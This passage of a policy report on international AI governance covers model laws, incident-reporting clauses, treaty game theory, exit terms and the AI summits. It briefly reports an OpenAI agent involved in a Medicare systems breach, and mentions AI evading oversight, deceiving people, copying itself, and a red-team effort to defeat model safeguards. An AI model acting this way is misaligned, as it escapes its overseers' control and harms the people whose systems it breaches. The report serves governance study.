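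Technical standards could make the contents easier to compare. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) takes as a precedent ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company can gain one certificate and show it to customers in many countries. AI testing is much less settled. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A developer could switch parts of a template on or off for each jurisdiction. However, the paper notes that evaluators lack standard test methods, which makes the evidence hard to verify or reproduce, so two regulators could receive identical forms and still be unable to compare the results.

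### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, a regulator accepts another regulator's tests or approvals as meeting its own rules. Countries that cannot test frontier models themselves have reason to want this, and so do developers. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* warns that competing national standards would leave companies facing differing, overlapping evaluations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that AI safety institutes start by agreeing on the steps for a particular evaluation, which each government would then write into its own rules.

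A law can recognize another country's safety findings while leaving the final decision to the local regulator. *Physical AI* (2026) argues for compatible safety evidence and investigation procedures, without automatic acceptance of another country's approval. For instance, a clause could require the regulator to accept a foreign institute's finding that a model can take over a corporate network, but let it decide whether to allow that model on the local market. Each country would then keep the political choice without having to repeat the most expensive work.

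The clause also has to specify whose tests count. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries partly on whether their accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement, and on whether they have signed AI cooperation agreements or taken part in joint investigations since 2024. These criteria are easy to check, but they measure a country's ability to cooperate more than the quality of its tests. A drafter should also require that the tester had access to the released version, was independent of the developer and published its method. Country A should recognize country B's own tests, but not tests that B accepts from other countries. Otherwise, if B accepts tests from anywhere, A loses control of its own standard.

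Lists of recognised testers should expire unless the regulator renews them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise pairs mutual recognition with periodic reviews of the standards. Trager, Harack and colleagues go further in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) and propose certifying whole jurisdictions, which would require an international body.

Caputo and colleagues wanted Britain to keep an emergency power because foreign assurances can fail. ControlAI's bill, which is mainly a ban, includes a fairly careful version of this power. When a dangerous ability reaches or approaches a level that threatens national security, a minister could order the developer or operator to stop or change what it is doing, even if it had broken no rule. The minister would have to give the evidence and consider milder measures. An order could last up to six months,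 and each renewal would need a review and a statement to Parliament.

In a country with no developers, the same power would mostly mean blocking local access to a model or ordering local data centres to stop running it. A government could abuse this power to favour a domestic company or silence a chatbot it dislikes. Countries that copy the power should therefore also copy its limits, and preferably add a quick appeal to a court.

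### Reaching foreign developers

ControlAI's bill creates offences only where a substantial part of the activity takes place in the United Kingdom. If every country copied that rule, their laws would rarely overlap, but a country without AI laboratories would have almost nothing to regulate. The EU's AI Act reaches further, covering providers and deployers outside the EU when the output of their AI systems is used inside it (*AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

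For Britain, Caputo and colleagues proposed a test of "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country, which doesn't depend on a sale or a local customer. It could therefore cover the OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach, which was not a product on the market. The foreseeability requirement protects developers from liability for freak accidents, but OpenAI could hardly argue that harm abroad from a capable agent with internet access was unforeseeable.

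A frontier model could foreseeably cause substantial harm almost anywhere, so if a hundred countries copied this foreseeable-harm test, each leading developer would come under a hundred laws. Caputo and colleagues meant the test as a constrained backstop, and a text for adoption abroad should keep it that way. The test could trigger a short list of duties, such as reporting incidents, answering urgent questions and obeying emergency orders. Routine testing and paperwork would apply only to companies that sell in the country, and recognition would remove most of the repetition.

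A law that applies to foreign companies also needs to ensure that regulators can reach them. The EU requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, but appointing one in every small country would be expensive. Several countries could accept the same regional representative, or a named official at the company who must answer within a day. Governments need a monitored contact point too, so that a notice like OpenAI's does not wait in a public inbox.

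### What a small regulator can do

A law for adoption in small states should rely on duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents, keep records and hand over copies of filings made elsewhere. A handful of officials can check whether a document exists, arrived on time and matches what the company told a larger regulator, but they cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

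The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a useful way to enforce such duties. Developers must keep test results, incident reports and similar records for at least six years. If a developer fails to produce them, a court may assume that the missing records would have counted against it. This makes hiding evidence risky even when no regulator can look for it.

Duties can also vary with the size of the developer. Policy Gradients explains that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also need an auditor to certify that they follow their own safety framework, and only very large ones would face an outside judgement of whether their safety practices are good enough. A small country could adopt the reports and certificates and rely on a bigger regulator for the judgement. The certificates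 would provide limited assurance, because a company could earn one by following a weak framework.

Penalties also need to be enforceable in the country that adopts them. ControlAI's bill includes fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but a small state may be unable to collect that from a company with no local assets. It would do better to withhold things it controls, such as public contracts and permission to sell to local businesses.

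### Clauses that wait for other countries

A trigger clause delays a legal duty until enough other countries have adopted a matching one. With such a clause, a small country can be the first to pass a strict law without being the only one to face developers' threats to withhold their models. Older laws in other fields suggest that these clauses work best for large markets. In 1975 Maine offered to let in banks from any US state that would let in Maine's banks, but no state accepted until 1982. In 1984 the United States made protection for foreign chip designs depend on similar protection for American ones. Japan passed a law to protect chip designs the next year, and the European Community adopted a directive in 1986.

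An AI trigger should therefore count combined market size as well as the number of countries. It should not require the United States or China to join, since that would give either of them a veto. The text could also list the articles that another country's law must match, and give a minister 90 days to publish a decision on whether it does. If a country later repeals its law, a one-year grace period would keep everyone else's duties from lapsing immediately.

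Incident reporting can start at once because it places little burden on developers and is useful even to the first country that adopts it. Only the burdensome provisions, such as a power to delay a release, need to wait.

### A worked example: reporting serious incidents

Existing texts set quite different deadlines for reporting incidents. CSIS compared the rules in this table, except for the FRONTIER Act, whose figure comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*.

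| Text | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent threat of death or serious injury |
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315, Massachusetts S. 2630 | Usually 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat of death or serious injury |
| Michigan HB 4668 | The developer may decide whether and how to report |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other listed harm |
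| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 72 hours |

The two example clauses below were invented for this reference. In the first, an imaginary country called Norland has written a duty that only Norland could use.

> **Illustration 1: home use only.** A company registered under the Companies Act that has trained a model in Norland using more than 10^26 FLOP must report a critical incident to the Directorate for AI Security within two working days, on Form 12. A critical incident is one that the Directorate considers a threat to the security of Norland. The Directorate may enter the company's premises to establish the cause.

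The redraft leaves blanks, in round brackets, for each country to fill.

> **Illustration 2: for adoption elsewhere**
>
> (1) A covered developer, wherever it is established, must notify (designated authority) of a serious AI incident that has harmed, or is likely to harm, people or computer systems in (enacting State).
>
> (2) A serious AI incident is an event in which the operation, misuse or theft of an AI model contributes to: (a) death or serious injury; (b) serious disruption of an essential service; (c) unauthorised entry to a computer system of a public body or essential service; or (d) loss of the developer's ability to stop or correct the model.
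>
> (3) The developer must send the notice within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that the incident has occurred, or within 24 hours if life is in immediate danger.
>
> (4) The notice must contain the information listed in Annex A. The developer may instead send, within the same time, a copy of the notice it gave to an authority listed in Annex B, if the copy contains that information.
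>
> (5) The designated authority may share the notice with any authority listed in Annex B that will keep confidential information secure.
>
> (6) Annex C defines "covered developer". (Responsible minister) may amend the annexes by order, after consulting the other States that have enacted this section.

Norland's version covers only companies registered and training models in Norland, so a country without developers would gain nothing by copying it. Paragraph 1 instead bases coverage on where the harm occurs. The threshold is now in Annex C, so a country can base it on the developer's size and change the figure without a new act. However, countries' annexes can become different over time, and paragraph 6 requires only consultation.

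Norland also let its directorate decide what counted as critical. Paragraph 2 replaces that judgement with a list that a foreign company can apply without knowing Norland's security policy. The list is deliberately broader than the US definitions of catastrophic risk, because a trigger of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would have excluded the Medicare breach. A list can still miss a kind of incident nobody thought of.

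The redraft sets deadlines in hours because working days vary with national holidays. The deadlines match New York's, so a developer can prepare one notice for several countries. A list of required information replaces Form 12, and drafters could borrow from the OECD's 2025 common framework for AI incident reports to write it. Accepting copies of the same notice saves the developer work and gives a small regulator the same facts as a large one.

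The redraft omits the power to enter premises because developers would have no premises in most adopting countries. Paragraph 5 lets those countries pass the report to a regulator in a country where the developer does have premises, but they still depend on the developer's home government to act. A good practical test for this arrangement, from *Physical AI*, is whether investigators can follow an incident across borders without losing track of who was responsible or unnecessarily exposing sensitive information. Norland can keep its power of entry in a separate section that other countries don't need to copy.

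If Australia had enacted the redraft and listed OpenAI's developer category in Annex C, paragraph 2(c) would have covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August 2026, so the company would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. The clause would not have shortened the weeks between the breach and its discovery. A developer that does not monitor its agents may never have reasonable grounds to believe that anything has happened, so the law also needs a duty to monitor them, which would be considerably more expensive to meet and harder for a small regulator to check.

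## The case for a binding treaty

If the United States stopped developing more capable AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use these rough estimates in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to argue that a halt has to be global. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten everyone no matter who built it.

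Copied laws and voluntary promises cannot produce a global halt, because nobody has to copy a law or keep a promise. Limits on frontier AI also invite free-riding, since a country that holds back its developers gives up revenue and perhaps military power. A treaty lets a government offer to hold back on condition that the others do too, which no legislature can do alone.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, add that competition between states can push all of them to neglect safety, and that monitoring developers requires international cooperation because the chip supply chain is global. These arguments don't apply to every AI harm. A country can protect its citizens from biased hiring software on its own, for example. The case for a treaty is strongest where restraint means giving up significant benefits and one country's failure can hurt all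 the others.

### Why free-riding keeps treaties small

No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if its members are better off inside it than outside. The economist Scott Barrett modelled this problem for pollution treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). His reasoning applies whenever restraint burdens the state that exercises it and benefits all states.

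Suppose ten identical states are deciding whether to hold back their AI developers. Each state that holds back makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to every state, including itself. In doing so, it gives up benefits worth 2.5. The numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

Suppose ten states are each deciding whether to hold back on AI development. A state that holds back gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. Acting alone, it would lose more than it gains, so no state holds back and everyone gets 0. If all ten held back, each would get 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. A treaty lets its members choose what is best for them as a group. With two members, each state's restraint gives the pair a total benefit of 2, which is less than the 2.5 that state gives up, so neither holds back. With three members, the total benefit is 3, so all three hold back.

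| States holding back | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 75 |

The coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop holding back, and its own payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0. But no fourth state joins, because it gets 3 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. With only three members, the ten states together lose 52.5 of the 75 they could have had. Outsiders also get six times as much as members, which discourages states from joining.

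Four members could threaten to abandon all restraint if one of them left. But the remaining three would each lose 0.5 by carrying out the threat, so the fourth has little reason to believe it.

Raising the cost of restraint to 6.5 makes a coalition of seven stable, because if any member left, the remaining six would no longer find restraint worthwhile and the coalition would end. But full cooperation would then be worth only 35. Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from them.

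The model also helps explain which laws can spread by copying. If a state lost only 0.8 by holding back, every state would do so unprompted, because each would gain 1 from its own restraint. States may lose that little by requiring incident reports, but they lose more by limiting training.

### When one defector is enough

In Barrett's example, each state's restraint adds a little safety. People who fear superintelligence think that safety requires every state to hold back. To represent this, suppose that each state gets a benefit of 10 if all ten states hold back, and nothing if even one does not. Holding back still reduces a state's payoff by 2.5.

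If a state expects the other nine to hold back, it now has no reason to free-ride, because breaking away would save it 2.5 and lose it 10. But if it expects any other state to break away, it has no reason to hold back, because it would lose 2.5 and gain nothing. The two stable outcomes are that all ten states hold back or that none does.

The treaty's main purpose is to give governments confidence in one another. In this example, holding back is worthwhile for a state only if it sees more than a 25% chance that all nine others will do the same. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be about 86% sure of each one. This is why treaty proposals devote so much space to inspections and chip tracking.

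The result also depends on every government believing in the danger. A state that puts the chance of its own project causing the catastrophe below 25% would do better, on average, to break away. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 100 for every state, instead of only cancelling the benefit of 10, that threshold would fall to about 2%. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments stop. Their argument is persuasive if governments count extinction as an enormous loss, but they admit that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. To deal with states that misjudge the risk, their draft treaty permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a superintelligence project.

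### Cutting off outsiders

Barrett later showed that a credible threat to restrict trade with outsiders can hold a large treaty together. In the original example of ten states, suppose that members stop trading AI chips and products with non-members, and that both states lose 0.6 for each trading relationship broken.

With five members, an outsider gets a payoff of 2 but would get only 1.1 by joining, so the group breaks up. With seven members, an outsider gets 2.8 but would get 4.3 by joining, and no member gains by leaving. Membership then grows to ten, at which point leaving would reduce a state's payoff from 7.5 to 3.6. A treaty with this kind of trade rule should therefore take effect only after enough states have ratified it.

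If members carried out this threat and refused to trade with a leaver, each of them would also lose 0.6, so they will be tempted to keep trading. Trager and colleagues, who proposed that an international body certify whole jurisdictions, suggest a remedy. A country could keep its certificate only if its own law banned imports made with AI from uncertified countries and, in the strongest version, exports of AI chips to them. A member that kept trading with a leaver would risk being cut off itself. Governments would then need to act together to avoid enforcing the rule, rather than to enforce it, as is normally the case.

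Aviation works partly like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

Trager and colleagues recognise that their stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a key market left. The example suggests how this could happen, since a few departures can push membership back below the point at which joining is worthwhile. Real states also differ greatly in size, so losing the United States would matter far more than losing one of ten equal members.

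### Four designs

The table compares four designs. The framework convention is a general type, which Scholefield and colleagues describe from other people's proposals.

| Design | What it limits | Who must join | Who decides | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research that makes general AI more capable | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | A US–China council in which each has a veto | 12 months' notice, after giving up its large chip clusters |
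| Certified jurisdictions (Trager and colleagues) | Civilian frontier AI, through national licences | Any willing group, though large markets matter most | An international body sets standards and national regulators apply them | It loses its certificate and access to members' markets |
| Conditional safety treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Models above a compute threshold that auditors find too risky | The United States and China | AI safety institutes | The proposal lists no exit terms |
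| Framework convention | Little at first; protocols add limits later | As many states as possible | The parties, one protocol at a time | The text would have to say |

### What a treaty would limit

Most proposals start from a compute threshold, but Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above this limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.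 Medical AI, self-driving cars and other uses that officials consider safe could get exemptions.

A compute limit would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match what now takes 10^26. The draft therefore also bans research aimed at making general AI more capable, although Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

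The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the draft treaty to defend. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. A few researchers with eight chips are much harder for inspectors to find than a giant data centre, because they could be almost anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, likewise expect that as dangerous training needs less hardware, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

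The draft is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues designed it to prevent anyone from training dangerous models, and they warn that a model able to automate much of AI research would require more invasive controls on how people run models. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would already be doing a substantial share of AI research when any agreement took effect.

Scholefield and colleagues would let development continue unless auditors object. AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test large models at intervals during development. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. This would restrict developers much less than a ban, so governments might accept it sooner. But it relies heavily on tests, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

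When tests are this weak, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views of where it should lie. Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers and the public that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require the developer to show that the model is safe, though they accept that nobody can yet do so fully. Righetti's approach would probably let most models through, and a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's would stop them all.

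Trager and colleagues propose that countries license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. They leave out military AI because they expect arms control to take longer. A government could exploit this exemption by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry. The MIRI draft covers governments' own training runs, and Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models too.

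A framework convention would postpone most of these choices. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend listing the planned protocols in the original text, with a timetable for negotiating them. Otherwise the treaty might never go beyond general duties. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine possible protocols, covering shared benefits and decision-making as well as risk. Governments could sign a convention like this fairly soon, but they would still have to agree on all the important limits.

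### Who joins and who decides

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Amendments would take effect once the council agreed to them, and other governments could only recommend changes. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so a French or Indian developer would need American and Chinese permission to train a fairly small model.

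Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who holds power over AI. They expect most other states to join for security and access to AI hardware, or under pressure from sanctions. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it does with nuclear inspections. The two leading powers might like this council, but France and India have less obvious reasons to support it. The draft allows the council to add members, and other large states would presumably demand seats before joining.

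Certification is better for smaller countries because they could help found the system and, if they lacked expert staff, ask the international body to monitor their companies. Otherwise, national regulators would oversee their own firms, which reduces the risk that a rival's inspectors will steal trade secrets. Trager and colleagues suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for the governing board, since it reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

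A group of states could start certifying each other without the United States and China, but their threat to restrict trade would be weakest against those two. Countries that banned everything made with uncertified American AI would mostly hurt themselves. The group would have more influence if it included the places that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines.

### How a party leaves and when the limits end

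Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can normally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if all the other parties consent, or if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions. Governments are wary of giving up that much freedom over a technology that changes so quickly.

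*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how countries might leave an agreement in more detail than the earlier proposals do. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation used in training, while some weaker AI powers remain outside. He also assumes that members cannot remotely shut down each other's chips, so reputation is the main thing keeping them in. He then asks what conditions should be met before members raise the cap.

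Finke thinks a condition for ending a treaty should above all be accurate, meaning that members meet it only when the danger has really fallen. It should also, in order of importance, preserve sovereignty, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. Finke surveyed past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and none sets a goal that must be achieved before the whole treaty ends. Most only have rules for how a dissatisfied member can leave.

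The candidate conditions all have problems:

- A fixed time limit is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but says nothing about whether AI has become safer. Developers could also spend the final years preparing to race.
- A period without serious AI incidents would be weak evidence, because the cap itself might be preventing them. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident.
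- A single global AI project might reduce the pressure to race, but governments would first have to create an institution more powerful than many of its members.
- Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness gets the only high mark for accuracy. Unfortunately, nobody knows how to define enough progress.

One of Finke's examples shows why progress is hard to define. People spent about 3,000 hours trying to defeat a model's safeguards and found no method that worked on all ten harmful requests in the test. The developers then opened the test to the public, and several participants succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too early.

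Finke therefore recommends capping training first and settling the conditions for raising the cap later. A new organisation would propose these conditions during the first five years, and they would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made this necessary.

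The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on a scenario in which an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that had to give longer notice might still be bound when the outsider started training. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

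Under the MIRI draft, a state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. It would remain exposed to sabotage or attack if it later pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for such demanding exit terms, and they acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the consequences. A government determined to build superintelligence would have strong reason to keep its chips and ignore the clause. Under Finke's terms, however, a departing state could keep its data centres and start a large training run after only four months.

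The two plans also differ in what happens when the parties disagree. The MIRI draft has no end date, and the United States and China must both agree before anyone relaxes it, so either could keep the limits in place indefinitely, even if most experts thought AI had become safe. Finke's treaty expires unless its members agree to continue, so a government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait five years. Finke suggests a partial fix: the treaty could move to the next stage if a chosen group of members agreed, which would be enough without the rest. This would help only if the governments most eager to race could not block the group's decision.

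An expiry date probably makes a treaty easier to sign. But if one defector can cause the catastrophe, it also gives every member a deadline to prepare for the others to start racing again. It would be safer if the cap continued by default, with a scheduled vote on relaxing it.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and leading AI researchers, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. They gave examples, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human control, but left the final list to governments.

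The call gave governments about 15 months to reach an agreement. In July 2026, Finke still described efforts towards an international agreement as at a very early stage. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance met that month, but it is a forum for discussion and cannot make binding rules. By early December, governments had not reached the agreement the call demanded, and Britain did not plan to pursue its own global code until 2027.

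Some red lines would barely constrain governments. A state that already intends to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons loses almost nothing by promising to do so, and Barrett's model suggests that such promises are the easiest to get. A ban on AI systems that can copy themselves might constrain the leading developers much more.

Finke sees an advantage in limiting dangerous abilities directly, because a rule that accurately described the danger would need no separate condition for its removal. But nobody has yet defined those abilities in a way that a determined developer could not evade. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

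## The case for summits and shared science

Governments are unlikely to ban dangerous AI abilities while they disagree about how dangerous those abilities are and cannot test for them. Supporters of summits think a state will accept binding limits only once it shares a view of the risk with other states, has a public body that can test frontier models, and is used to meeting with them. Summits can help with all three before any treaty is ratified.

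As the ten-state example illustrated, when one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe, a government will hold back only if it believes in the danger and expects the others to hold back too. A scientific report that its own experts helped review is more likely to convince it of the danger than a warning from a rival. Governments have better grounds for trusting each other if their officials have dealt with one another for years and their institutes have run tests together. The institutes can also develop the reliable tests that treaty inspectors would need before a treaty is signed.

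Governments moved quickly from shared climate science to a treaty. They created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and they adopted a framework convention in 1992. But the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

Summits are also easy for a reluctant power to join. A declaration doesn't need a legislature's approval, so the United States and China can both endorse a text that neither would ratify as a treaty. For the same reason, their endorsement is weak evidence of what they will do. Supporters can reply that the first step has to be easy, because otherwise the countries that matter most won't take it.

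### Who endorsed what

Published counts of signatories differ, so these totals come from official copies of the texts.

| Text | Countries | Other bodies | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28, plus New Zealand since October 2024 | EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | EU | Yes | No |
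| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China have endorsed. More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi text as the Bletchley one, but it deals far less with severe risks. Barrett's model of treaties predicts roughly this pattern, since agreements that require little attract more members. The hosts' priorities also explain much of the change.

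### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

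The governments' promises were much more cautious than their description of the danger. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop safety policies that could differ with "national circumstances". They said frontier developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

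Even so, getting the American and Chinese governments to endorse the same statement about catastrophic harm was an achievement. A diplomat who wants to discuss loss of control can point to words both governments have already accepted.

One of the summit's best-known results was a scientific report that the declaration does not mention. The British government's statement to Parliament lists it separately, as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio that would bring together the latest research on frontier AI's capabilities and risks. The same statement announced the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would test models and work with other countries. Supporters of summits usually cite these two results, and neither depended on the wording of the declaration.

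A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the leaders of ten countries and the EU met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together. China had joined the broad statement about risk but was not part of this group, which was starting to work on tests. The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

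### Seoul, May 2024

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) contains the three texts that governments agreed on at the second summit. In the main declaration, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and supported the creation of more AI safety institutes. In an annex on safety science, they stated a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Its members might exchange information about models, monitor incidents and build evaluations together. But the leaders qualified this list with "may include" and "as appropriate", so no institute had to share anything.

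The ministers' statement is the most specific text on catastrophic risk that governments have produced at any of the summits. The ministers identified two kinds of ability that could create severe risks:

- helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission

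The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would be severe without adequate safeguards. A threshold could depend on what the model can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how many people or other systems it reaches, and need not be based on compute. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

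The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the ministers' statement from Seoul as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Even one agreed threshold would have been useful, because legislators could have put it in their laws alongside or instead of a disputed compute figure, and treaty negotiators would have had something concrete to start from. But the ministers promised only to work towards proposals, with no duty to adopt them. China took part in the safety discussions in Seoul but did not join the statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not join it either.

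Sixteen companies made a separate set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They came from six countries and included Zhipu.ai from China, so the company list was in one respect broader than either government list. The full text is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy held in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. It also promised to:

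- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, as appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them
- describe how it would keep risks within those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights from theft
- decide in advance what it would do if a model crossed a threshold

In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below their threshold. Governments have made no comparable promise in any summit text. The weakness is that the companies set their own thresholds and judge whether they have crossed them. They promised to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and they may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

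The companies also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, unless publishing the details would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In those cases they should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models, so a company could meet that commitment by saying that no outsider was involved.

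On 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, the UK government added four companies to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. That brought the number of companies that had joined the commitments to twenty. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025.

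### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its agenda. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026), a Carnegie India history of the summit series, describes a turn towards the public interest, sustainability and access to infrastructure.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy of the joint statement with its list of signatories. Its priorities include reducing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, protecting jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The participants welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

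The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul nine months earlier.

France had a reasonable case for widening the agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer, and for many of them poor access to AI is a more immediate problem than a dangerous training run in California. They have more reason to attend a summit that deals with their own concerns. But France could have widened the agenda without dropping the thresholds, which were the most promising work left unfinished at Seoul.

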